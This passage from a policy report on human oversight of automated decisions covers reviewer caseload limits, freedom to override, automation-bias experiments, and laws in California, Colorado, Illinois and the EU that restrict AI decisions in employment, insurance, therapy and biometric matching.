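The official findings could settle some of this, but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that officials intended to withhold them until after the November elections.

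Until then, Minab is weak evidence for a caseload limit. If the analyst's note was in a system that the targeting staff never saw, another hour per target might not have helped. If cuts to civilian-harm staff left nobody with time to look for the note, a limit would have been relevant. US forces have also made deadly mistakes when working at a slower pace. Crootof (2026) cites a 2015 strike on an Afghan medical facility that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians. Since Minab, US Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The AI verification may catch outdated records, but it also gives the staff another AI output to assess.

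### The limit of 100 slides a day

Cervical screening has the most developed caseload rule. Paxton (2010) reports in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* that before 1988, some US laboratories paid smear examiners per case or gave them quotas of more than 200 slides a day. After newspapers exposed these "Pap mills", Congress passed a law that led to a national limit.

Under the federal rules in the eCFR, nobody may screen more than 100 slides in 24 hours across all the laboratories where they work. They must spread 100 slides over at least eight hours, an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide. Someone who screens for four hours may examine no more than 50. A supervisor must also set a personal limit for each screener, based partly on a second look at 10 percent of the slides the screener judged negative, and reassess that limit at least every six months. The 100-slide limit is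 an "absolute maximum," and laboratories may not use it as a performance target.

Automated imaging made it harder to count slides toward the daily limit. The software selects the parts of each slide that look most suspicious, and the screener examines those first. If they look normal, the screener can report the slide as negative; otherwise, the screener has to examine the whole slide. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved one such device in 2003 with a limit of 200 slides a day and another in 2008 with a limit of 170. The instructions included these limits but not how to count a slide that needed both kinds of examination. Some inspectors accepted up to 200 imaged slides if the laboratory recorded them separately, while government inspectors counted differently.

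In July 2010, the FDA's *How Laboratorians Can Safely Calculate Workload* brought imaged slides under the general limit of 100. *Cytology Workload Issues* (Gutierrez, 2016), a presentation by an FDA official, gives the equivalent times.

| What the screener examines | Counts as | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Selected areas only | 0.5 slides | 2.4 minutes |
| Whole slide only | 1 slide | 4.8 minutes |
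| Selected areas, then the whole slide | 1.5 slides | 7.2 minutes |

A screener who never needed to look beyond the selected areas could therefore examine 200 slides in a day. If 20 percent of slides also needed a full examination, the maximum would fall to 142. This is a sensible model for AI review because it gives people more time for cases where they find something wrong. If rewriting a decision takes three times as long as accepting a draft, a benefits agency could count an accepted draft as one case and a rejected draft as three.

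There is little evidence for the figure of 100. Gutierrez attributes it to expert consensus, and Ann Moriarty, a pathologist who chaired a professional committee on the subject, told Paxton that nobody had a scientific basis for it. A government study of 102 screeners found that a full examination took a median of about 4.8 minutes, but those screeners were already working under the limit, and the time people take doesn't show how long they need to find the cancers. Research on accuracy suggests a lower limit for imaged slides. Elsheikh and colleagues (2010) found that accuracy fell significantly when screeners using one of the devices examined more than 100 slides a day. In *Automated Cytology Workload* (2012), the consultant Gary Gill told a federal advisory committee that almost any lower limit would be an improvement, though changing the numbers wouldn't be enough.

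Not all regulators have moved in that direction. New York has a stricter limit of 80 cervical slides a day, which a laboratory director can raise to 96 for an accurate and experienced screener. In August 2026, the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) proposed raising the general limit to 100. The proposal would still require laboratories to reassess screeners every three months during their first year with an imaging device, which is a useful precaution.

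In practice, the maximum tends to become the norm. Robert Bredt, who inspected laboratories for the College of American Pathologists, estimated that 95 to 99 percent of screeners had a personal limit of 100 slides, even though supervisors are supposed to set each screener's limit individually. Bredt had also never seen a laboratory catch one of its own screeners going too fast. Laboratories checked that nobody exceeded 100 slides but didn't divide the slides by the hours worked. When government inspectors found a breach, the laboratory had to re-examine every slide the person had screened that day. Moriarty nevertheless thought workload limits had improved quality much more than the annual slide test had.

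### Limits on working hours

Other safety-critical jobs mostly limit time on duty.

| Job | Limit |
|---|---|
| US airline pilot in a two-person crew | 8 or 9 hours of flying, depending on the start time, after at least 10 hours of rest |
| US truck driver | 11 hours of driving within 14 hours of starting work, after 10 hours off |
| US reactor operator | 16 hours in any 24, 26 in any 48 and 72 in any seven days |
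| European airport X-ray screener | Normally 20 minutes of continuous viewing |

These limits protect people from fatigue but not from having to work too fast. At 1.2 seconds per claim, a doctor could refuse 24,000 claims in an eight-hour day. A rule for AI review therefore needs to limit cases per hour as well as hours per day.

The right limit on hours also depends on the task, and regulators can get it wrong. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) found that airport screeners' detection held up over a full hour of simulated work. A benefits regulator could borrow a more flexible rule from aviation. US pilots who report being too tired to fly safely are not allowed to fly, even if the schedule permits it. Similarly, a referee who reports being unable to review another file properly could stop receiving new ones for the day.

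### Freedom to disagree

The EU already protects some reviewers by law. Its 2024 directive on platform work, which covers companies such as Uber, requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee automated decisions. Those staff must have the authority to override those decisions, and the platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat them for doing their job. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put this into national law, so nobody knows yet how well it works.

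Managers can discourage overrides without disciplining anyone. If a referee takes 15 minutes to approve a draft and an hour to replace one, a target of 25 decisions a day penalises every rejection. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that time pressure and productivity targets make it rational for officials to defer to the system. A rule could require deployers to exclude the extra time from productivity scores. It should also prohibit bonuses for overriding, because a referee could earn them by rejecting good drafts. An inspector could check whose overrides were correct, then compare the appraisals of people who override often with those of their colleagues.

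Paperwork has a similar effect. If software requires a written reason only when a reviewer disagrees, agreeing is the quickest way to clear the queue. A rule could require a reason either way, and a reason for agreeing should be specific to the case. A referee could name the strongest evidence against the draft and explain why it isn't enough. Writing 200 reasons a day at two minutes each would take nearly seven hours, about the work of one extra referee. Reviewers may still paste in stock phrases or get AI to write the reasons. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, recounts a 404 Media report that several contractors hired to grade OpenAI's chatbot answers lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

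Reviewers who reconsider a decision also need to be independent of whoever made it. In one case ProPublica followed, Cigna refused to pay $350 for a patient's vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient had no record of a deficiency, which the test was meant to detect. A reviewer from outside the company reversed it, seven months after the test. One case can't show how often this happens, but a rule could at least bar reviewers from reporting to the manager responsible for the original decision.

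Finally, a referee who finds the same fault in draft after draft needs a way to stop the system from producing more, because rejecting each one protects only the people whose files that referee sees. An agency could let any referee pause one type of draft, such as refusals that involve medical evidence, until a senior lawyer reviews the problem the next day. It would need referees who can write those decisions by hand during a pause. Some pauses will turn out to be unnecessary, so the agency must not punish a referee for an honest mistake.

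### Experiments on time pressure, incentives and judging first

Time pressure doesn't always make people follow AI more often. Rosbach and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. The experts gave up a correct estimate for wrong advice 7 percent of the time. Time pressure didn't increase that rate, but it appeared to make wrong advice distort their estimates more. The study was small, and people who have already recorded an answer may be better protected than a referee who starts from the draft.

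Incentives seem to affect how well people review automated output. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people who had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors with an automated aid. This supports judging reviewers on whether their decisions are right rather than on how quickly they make them. Spatola cites a Stanford analysis that found that explanations from an AI system reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, including when people have a good reason to examine the output.

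Several experiments have tested interfaces that make people think before they see or accept the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some had to choose before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it or ask for it. They followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away, though they still followed some. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a deployer that relies on user satisfaction might remove the most effective designs.

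Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer can also make people ignore good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for abnormalities in X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. They didn't take longer overall, which weakens the usual objection that this design slows people down. A regulator that requires a first judgement should still check that it improves final decisions.

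### Costs and backlogs

A caseload limit without enough staff creates a queue. Suppose an agency receives 200 appeals a day and its referees can decide only 180 under the limit. After 250 working days, 5,000 people will be waiting, and a new appeal will take more than five weeks to reach the front. Someone who has lost a job may miss rent in that time, even if the decision is correct. In medicine, a longer wait for a scan result can delay treatment. A regulator should phase in the limit as deployers hire, and publish waiting times alongside error rates.

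The agency can also reserve the longest reviews for the decisions that could do the most harm. If 80 of its 200 drafts refuse benefits and get 30 minutes each, while the other 120 award them and get five, the work takes nine reviewers instead of 17. The agency will then miss more wrongful awards, which cost public money and which claimants may later have to repay. Reviewers may also prefer to work selectively. In grading workshops run by Faas and colleagues, participants preferred focusing on borderline answers and the AI's known weaknesses to checking everything. The agency would still need to sample the lightly checked drafts at random to find out whether it had misjudged where the errors were.

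Without AI, if referees spent two hours on each decision, 200 decisions a day would take 67 referees. Having 17 referees spend 30 minutes checking each AI draft would still save about three-quarters of the staff time. But Nevada officials said that some decisions took only ten minutes to write by hand. With a 30-minute minimum, reviewing an AI draft of those decisions would take longer than writing them, so the regulator should either let review times vary with the case or expect the agency to write the simple decisions without AI.

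## Decisions that may not be automated

Training, practice and smaller caseloads can make people better at checking AI. A legislature can also restrict what AI may decide, so that a high-stakes decision can't go ahead without a person. California and Colorado passed several such laws in 2026, covering dismissal, health insurance and psychotherapy. These laws largely rest on the assumption that a decision is better, or at least fairer, when a person makes it, but the evidence for this is mixed.

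### Five kinds of restriction

The restrictions differ in how much they leave for the AI to do. The list runs roughly from strictest to loosest, with a current law for each:

- Ban on AI in a task: Therapists in Illinois may not let AI detect a client's emotions or mental state, under the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*.
- Two-person confirmation: Article 14 of the EU's AI Act prevents deployers from acting on some biometric matches until two people have separately confirmed them.
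- Mandatory corroboration: A California employer that relies mainly on software to dismiss someone will need a person to corroborate the decision, under the law printed in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026).
- Ban on AI as the sole decider: Clinics in California may not let AI "independently perform" a clinical function that legally requires a licence, under the law in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026). The AI can still make recommendations. Article 22 of the GDPR is a broader example, with more exceptions.
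- Automation of favourable outcomes only: Health insurers in Colorado may use AI to speed up approvals, but a clinician must approve any refusal on medical grounds, under the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026).

A stricter rule doesn't always protect people better. For example, two officers who each glance at a face match may protect a suspect less than one officer who studies it for ten minutes.

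Some restrictions also protect jobs. *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) reports that California now requires public school employees to be human and bars its state university from replacing faculty with AI. Error rates matter less for laws like these, because lawmakers might want human teachers even if software taught equally well.

### California's rule on discipline and dismissal

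Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, a year after vetoing a broader version. It applies from 1 July 2027 and covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgment, if the result materially affects people. The law has one rule for employers that rely "solely" on such a system and another for those that rely on it "primarily", but it defines neither word.

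The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) describes a company whose AI cameras penalised delivery drivers when other cars cut them off, which cost some drivers a bonus. To see how the rules might work, suppose a similar system gives a California driver a low safety score for braking hard five times and recommends dismissal.

If the software sends the dismissal letter itself, the employer has relied solely on it and broken the law. If a manager dismisses the driver mainly because of the score, the employer has relied primarily on the software and must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If the manager was already planning to dismiss the driver over customer complaints and gave the score little weight, the duty to corroborate probably doesn't apply.

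The corroboration can come from performance evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews or witness interviews, but also from the data that the system itself used. A manager who watches the video will see the other cars cutting in. If they only open the event log, they will find the same five episodes of hard braking that the software reported, which shows that the software counted correctly but not that the driver did anything wrong. The law doesn't clearly rule out either method.

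In June 2026 the bill still required a human reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but lawmakers later removed this requirement. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that they also replaced "worker" with "employee" and dropped most references to "deactivation", the closing of a platform worker's account. The bill would therefore probably not protect a driver like those who sued Uber in Amsterdam if California treats that driver as an independent contractor.

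Under the final law, the employer can't use an output to discipline or dismiss anyone if the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. However, the employer chooses the reviewer, and the law doesn't require that person to have any training or expertise, spend a minimum amount of time on the review, or ask for the employee's account. The driver is the person most likely to know about the other cars, but may first learn of the score from the notice that comes with the dismissal.

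That notice must state that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated its output. The employee can then ask for a description of the data about them that the system used. An employer that believes it relied on the software only in part doesn't have to send the notice, so the employee may never learn that software was involved. If a case reaches the authorities and they show that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it didn't rely primarily on it or that it followed the rules. This shift in the burden of proof is valuable, but it helps only employees who suspect that software was involved.

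Business groups opposed the bill. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the California Chamber of Commerce cited compliance costs and potential penalties. A coalition that included the Chamber also told legislators that the bill could discourage tools that help reduce bias. The coalition has a point, because SB 947 doesn't require a prejudiced manager who dismisses someone without using software to corroborate anything. But that is a reason to require evidence for every dismissal, rather than to drop the requirement when software is involved.

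Some employers may need to change very little to comply. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) describes a 2018 letter in which a lawyer for Amazon wrote that its system generated warnings and dismissals over productivity "without input from supervisors". Amazon replied that supervisors could override the system. A company with such a system could comply by having a supervisor confirm the figures in the productivity log. To prevent this, a regulator could require the reviewer to hear the employee's account and check at least one source of evidence that the software didn't use.

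### Refusals of medical care

Health insurers can refuse to pay for treatment they consider medically unnecessary. The Cigna case showed that a doctor can sign such a refusal in about a second. California and Colorado both allow only clinicians to issue these refusals, but impose different requirements on them.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids AI to "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity, according to AGORA's copy, *California SB 1120* (2024). A doctor or other licensed professional competent in the specific clinical issues must make that decision, and must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

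Without the words "delay" and "modify", an insurer could let its software leave expensive requests in a queue, or cut twenty sessions of physiotherapy to ten, and claim that the AI had not refused any care. The law also sets deadlines for decisions about current or future care, normally five business days after the insurer has the necessary information, or 72 hours if the patient faces an imminent and serious threat to their health.

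From 1 January 2027, Colorado law bars insurers from refusing care on medical grounds solely because of an AI output. A competent clinician must review and approve the refusal, and someone must also check the terms of the patient's insurance plan. Insurers must tell regulators what qualifications their reviewers have.

Suppose an AI system recommends refusing back surgery because the patient hasn't tried physiotherapy, but a letter in the medical record describes six months of it. In California, the clinician makes the decision and must consider the patient's history, so missing the letter would be hard to excuse. In Colorado, the clinician approves a refusal that the AI has already prepared, and the law doesn't list what the clinician must read. The California clinician also gets more practice at deciding cases, which should help preserve the skill. Neither law sets a minimum time per case.

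Colorado expressly allows AI to speed up approvals, which can save clinicians' time. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 requests a month and its AI approves 8,000 of them. If a clinician needs ten minutes per request, reviewing the other 2,000 takes 333 hours, compared with 1,667 hours for all 10,000. Most patients get an immediate answer, and clinicians can concentrate on the cases where a mistake could leave someone without treatment. The insurer should still check a random sample of the approvals, because the AI could approve unnecessary surgery, which is also harmful.

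This approach works less well when one person's gain is another's loss. An employer that picks ten applicants to interview rejects all the others, so it can't automate only the favourable decisions. Even in the Nevada appeal, an automatic award would favour the worker but might harm a former employer who opposed the claim and whose unemployment taxes could rise. A rule that lets AI make only favourable decisions therefore has to specify whose interests count.

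### Limits on AI psychotherapy

The Illinois law, in force since August 2025, bars AI from communicating therapeutically with clients, making independent therapeutic decisions or detecting emotions. AI may draft treatment plans if a licensed professional reviews and approves them. It may also handle scheduling, billing and therapy notes, but the client must consent before a therapist uses it with a recorded or transcribed session. Fines can reach $10,000 per violation.

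The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) allows AI to communicate with a client during therapy only if the therapist takes part in real time. Reading the transcript afterwards doesn't count. This is one of the few oversight rules that require a person to be present in time to correct an error. If a chatbot responds badly to a client who mentions suicide, the therapist can step in at once.

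Requiring therapists to participate in real time also means that AI can't increase the number of people they see, because a therapist with 25 hours a week for clients can supervise no more than 25 hours of AI sessions. Someone facing a three-month wait for an appointment will still wait three months, and may turn to a general-purpose chatbot in the meantime. Colorado exempts coaching, journaling and other wellness tools if they don't diagnose or treat mental disorders and clearly disclose that they aren't a substitute for clinical care. Illinois exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. The strictest rules therefore apply when a licensed professional is involved, even though that professional is the person best able to notice when the AI gives bad advice.

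There is some evidence that a therapy chatbot can help. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) assigned 210 adults to a chatbot called Therabot or a waiting list. Symptoms of depression and anxiety improved more in the chatbot group, but the trial didn't compare the chatbot with a therapist, so it doesn't show that removing the therapist is safe. Staff checked the chatbot's messages only after they had been sent, which wouldn't satisfy Colorado's real-time rule outside approved research.

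Other states have reached different conclusions. DHInsights reports that Vermont passed a law in June 2026 that generally bars companies from offering AI mental health services unless a mental health professional provides them. On 30 September, California Governor Newsom vetoed a bill on AI and mental health professionals, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Colorado's House Bill 26-1139 bars health insurers from covering psychotherapy that an AI system conducts.

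### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 of the AI Act applies its two-person rule to remote biometric identification, such as comparing a face on a street camera with a police database. Lawmakers have postponed this rule along with the Act's other oversight duties for high-risk systems.

The advantage of a second officer depends on whether the two make different mistakes. Suppose each officer wrongly confirms 20 percent of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4 percent. But a face search picks out the people in the database who look most like the suspect, so some false matches will look right to almost anyone. If both officers always confirm the closest 10 percent of false matches, and their other mistakes are independent, both will confirm about 11 percent. The second officer still helps, but much less than if all their mistakes were independent.

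Requiring two confirmations also causes more correct matches to be rejected. If each officer independently rejects 10 percent of them, the pair will reject 19 percent. That may be acceptable to avoid arresting the wrong person. It would do more harm than good in cancer screening, where requiring two doctors to agree before recalling a patient could leave more cancers untreated.

EU or national law can waive the rule for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. This is a large exception, since these authorities are among the most likely users of remote identification, and their mistakes can deprive people of their liberty. Long queues at an airport may be a good reason for a quicker check, but an officer about to make an arrest usually has time to ask a colleague.

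### Whether a person improves the decision

Most of these laws are based on the assumption that adding a person makes decisions better. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this by pooling 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

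The average combines different results. When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together tended to beat either alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time and people using it 69 percent. In another, on identifying birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent.

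This meta-analysis is now mainly of historical interest, because most of the systems in it were much weaker than current AI. But the pattern it found should worry lawmakers more as AI improves, because people will outperform AI at fewer tasks. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone already did better on written cases than physicians using it.

Better ways of working together can narrow the gap. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues had 70 clinicians diagnose written cases. The clinician and the AI each gave an opinion, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85 percent when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 percent when it went second, compared with 75 percent using ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 90 percent, which wasn't significantly different from either combination, so there was no sign that adding a clinician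 improved on the AI alone. But written cases leave out much of a doctor's work, such as noticing that a patient is too embarrassed to mention a symptom.

Evidence from breast screening is more favourable to human involvement. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower et al., 2023) reports results for 55,581 women. Two radiologists together found 250 cancers, AI alone found 246, and one radiologist plus AI found 261, 15 more than AI alone. The "AI alone" result also depended partly on people, because radiologists discussed suspicious scans before deciding whom to recall.

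The larger Swedish screening trial, MASAI, tested whether AI could safely replace some of the human reading. In the trial's AI group, software scored each scan for cancer risk from 1 to 10. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist, instead of the usual two, read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. With this method, the trial reduced radiologists' workload while finding more cancers.

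The remaining concern was that radiologists might be missing dangerous cancers that would appear later. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the AI group met the trial's standard for being no worse.

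A law requiring two human readers for every scan would have prevented the reduction in reading work in MASAI, with no sign that it would have helped patients. The trial is good evidence for replacing the second reader in most cases. But at least one radiologist still read every scan, so it doesn't show what would happen if AI cleared the low-risk scans alone.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

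A short formula shows why the same human review can help with one system and do harm with another:

Share of wrong decisions after review = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the AI's error rate, c is the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and f is the share of its correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change. In the earlier Nevada example, e was 10 percent, c was 60 percent and f was 5 percent, so review reduced the share of wrong decisions from 10 to 8.5 percent.

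If the provider improves the tool so that only 2 percent of drafts are wrong, and the referees perform as before, review raises the share of wrong decisions from 2 percent to 5.7 percent, because the referees have fewer errors to fix and more good drafts to spoil. With these referees, review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if the tool is wrong more than about 7.7 percent of the time. In practice, referees might reject fewer drafts as they noticed the improvement, but they would then probably miss more errors too.

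The value of human review depends on how much harm each error does as well as on the number of errors. In 1,000 decisions with the improved tool, the referees correct 12 errors and introduce 49. Review still does more good than harm if each error they correct would have done ten times as much harm as each one they introduce. This could happen if the referees review only refusals, because a worker can lose their home after a wrongful refusal, while a wrongful award costs the state some money. This difference in harm is the best argument for automating only favourable decisions.

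### Reasons to restrict a more accurate system

Even if an AI system makes fewer mistakes, a person may have a right to a human decision. Colorado's legislature gave a reason that doesn't depend on accuracy when it declared that health care decisions must rest on "compassion, clinical judgment, and individualized understanding". But the right is worth much less if the human decision-maker doesn't listen to the person affected. SB 947 guarantees that a person looked at the decision, but it doesn't guarantee the employee a conversation with that person.

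A human decision can be easier to challenge. SB 1120 requires an insurer that refuses care to give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the clinician responsible. The doctor can then call that clinician and point out evidence such as a letter about six months of physiotherapy. This benefit doesn't depend on the clinician being more accurate than the AI in general. But the call would be of little use if the clinician had only approved the AI's answer and couldn't explain it.

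Human decisions also limit the damage when many organisations use the same AI system. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a good candidate 30 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject that candidate is about six in a million. If all ten follow one AI tool that gives each the same answer, the chance is 30 percent. Each employer is as accurate as before, but a candidate whom the tool wrongly rejects is rejected by all ten. Human recruiters share prejudices, so their mistakes aren't fully independent, but they are unlikely to overlap as much as those of employers following one tool. Banning AI as the sole decider preserves this variety only if recruiters sometimes overrule the tool.

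Restrictions on automation can also preserve human skill, as long as people still make the judgments themselves. A clinician who decides medical necessity from the patient's record keeps practicing that skill, but one who only approves an AI's refusals may not.

### Harm from the restrictions themselves

Delay is the most obvious drawback. If a state reserves refusals for clinicians and an insurer has too few clinicians, requests pile up. A patient who needs an answer within 72 hours may be better off with a prompt AI refusal that a doctor can appeal than with no decision at all. SB 1120's deadlines reduce this risk, but they also pressure clinicians to work faster. A legislature that reserves a decision for people therefore needs to ensure there are enough people to make it.

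A weak restriction can also discourage people from challenging a decision. Under SB 947, the dismissed driver learns that a person "corroborated" the result. The driver may assume that someone watched the video and give up, even though the manager only opened the log. Without the human check, the driver would at least know that a machine had made the decision and nobody had reviewed it. The notice would be less misleading if it stated what evidence the reviewer had examined.

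The most serious objection to these restrictions is that they could lower accuracy, but it doesn't apply everywhere. On written diagnostic cases, there is good reason to doubt that giving a clinician the final say improves accuracy. In mammography, a radiologist still seems to improve it. No comparable trials have tested AI alone against AI with a reviewer for dismissals or benefits appeals, so the evidence doesn't settle the question there.

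### Choosing a restriction

A regulator could first consider how easily the deployer can undo a mistake. If a bank's software wrongly blocks a card, an employee can unblock it in minutes, so automation with a fast human appeal may be enough. When a mistake cannot be undone, such as a night wrongly spent in a police cell, a person should confirm the software's result before anyone acts on it.

The regulator also needs to know whether anyone can find out which decisions were wrong. Missed breast cancers are usually discovered eventually, so researchers can compare screening with one reader, two readers or none. No similar test can show whether an employer should have dismissed someone. An employer can verify that another car cut in front of a driver, but two sensible managers may still disagree about whether bad driving justifies dismissal. Where the right answer is a matter of judgment, a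 claim that AI is more accurate is a weak reason to automate the decision, and the case for a human decision is stronger.

If errors are measurable, the regulator should compare how AI alone, people alone and the two together perform on the same kinds of cases. This would show whether review helps, as it appeared to in the Swedish screening study, or does harm, as with the improved Nevada tool. The comparison should also count each type of error separately.

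The table applies the first two criteria to the decisions in this section. The suggested restrictions are judgment calls that new results could change.

| Decision | Can the deployer undo a mistake? | Can anyone measure errors? | Restriction that seems to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a screening mammogram | Often not, if a missed cancer spreads | Yes, within a few years | At least one human reader for every scan, and two for high-risk scans |
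| Refusing medical treatment | Sometimes, if an appeal is quick | Partly, through independent medical review | AI may approve, but a clinician decides refusals from the patient's record |
| Dismissing an employee | Partly, through reinstatement and back pay | The facts, but not the final judgment | Corroboration that includes the employee's account and evidence the software didn't use |
| Arresting someone after a face match | No | Yes, once police establish the person's identity | Two separate confirmations by people who have passed a test with lookalikes |
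| Psychotherapy for someone at risk of suicide | No | Only slowly and with difficulty | A therapist taking part in real time |

These restrictions won't work if reviewers can no longer do the task, so a regulator should test reviewers without AI before requiring their approval. If radiologists can still find cancers that the AI misses, requiring a human reader makes sense. If they can't, the regulator could require retraining, find another way to catch the AI's errors, or let the AI work alone where trials show that this is safer. If the AI also performs badly, deployers shouldn't use it for that decision.

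AI will improve and people will get out of practice, so a restriction based on people's greater accuracy should have a review date. A legislature could require a new comparison every three years and let the regulator loosen or tighten the rule according to the results. Some people would need to keep practising without AI between comparisons, because otherwise the next one would underestimate how well people can decide when they are in practice. A restriction based on a right to be heard doesn't need to pass the same test, but lawmakers should then require an actual hearing.

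## Making the organisation answer for oversight

Most of the rules described so far aim to make individual reviewers better at catching wrong outputs. Critics argue that this puts the duty on the wrong party. The agency, not the Nevada referee, chose the AI tool, set the number of drafts per day and decided how many people to hire. The critics would therefore make the agency prove that its decisions are sound and hold its leaders responsible when they aren't.

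### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green (2021) made this argument about governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green surveyed 41 policy documents, of which 20 restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. After comparing these policies with research on how people use algorithms, Green concluded that people can't reliably provide the protection that any of the policies is meant to ensure. For example, judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode risk scores, frequently to detain people the tool had recommended releasing.

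A promise of oversight can also make a bad system easier to adopt. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion in sentencing. It upheld the sentence in that case on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because there is no reason to use the score if it can't change any sentence, and if it can, the court should have looked harder at whether it was accurate and fair. Green would have officials improve or stop using any tool they distrust so much that they want people to override it regularly.

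When such a system fails, the person closest to the decision tends to get the blame. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system misidentified him, and the three companies behind the system immediately blamed the people who had used it. The police chief later said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and noted that the detective and the commanding officer had faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The detective should have investigated more carefully, but the department's leaders had chosen to use a tool with that error rate.

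Madeleine Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Operators in this position may well have made a mistake, but they answer for an outcome that more powerful people largely determined. The EU's data protection supervisor likewise warns organisations against using a human reviewer to deflect accountability (EDPS, 2025).

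Green's conclusion about people's ability to oversee AI is probably too sweeping. Green acknowledges that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's errors, and in Swedish breast screening a radiologist working with AI found more cancers than AI alone. Still, human review works only for some tasks, which is a good reason not to assume it works in any given case, and Green's alternative requires only that regulators not make this assumption.

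### An experiment on biased advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would stop a biased AI system from affecting their choices. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes and decided how much of the return on a loan to give back to the lender. The researchers used the results to train AI models to predict who would do well as an employee or a borrower. A "generic" version considered gender and nationality, while a "fair" version left them out.

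Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between 12 pairs of applicants. The researchers randomly assigned 460 to work without AI, 474 to see recommendations from the fair version and 477 to see those from the generic one. They told the last group that relying on the system might lead participants to discriminate. All participants earned more if the applicant they chose had performed well.

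The warning didn't prevent discrimination. Participants followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Participants without AI tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI, which strongly favoured men. The generic AI also made participants less likely to choose Italians, and the fair AI didn't remove nationality bias.

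However, even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. An employer with such figures could boast of a very high override rate, even though the AI had biased its recruiters' choices against women.

Switching to the fair version reduced gender bias more than warning professionals about the generic one did, and employers, not recruiters, choose which version to use. But the fair version of the lending model was less accurate. It was right 84.5 percent of the time, compared with 91.7 percent for the generic version, though the researchers didn't check either figure on a separate set of applicants. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override.

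Adding numbers is very unlike a real job, and participants earned money for picking strong performers, not for treating applicants fairly. Many employers reward recruiters similarly, so the result may apply to real hiring better than the task suggests.

### Evidence before use

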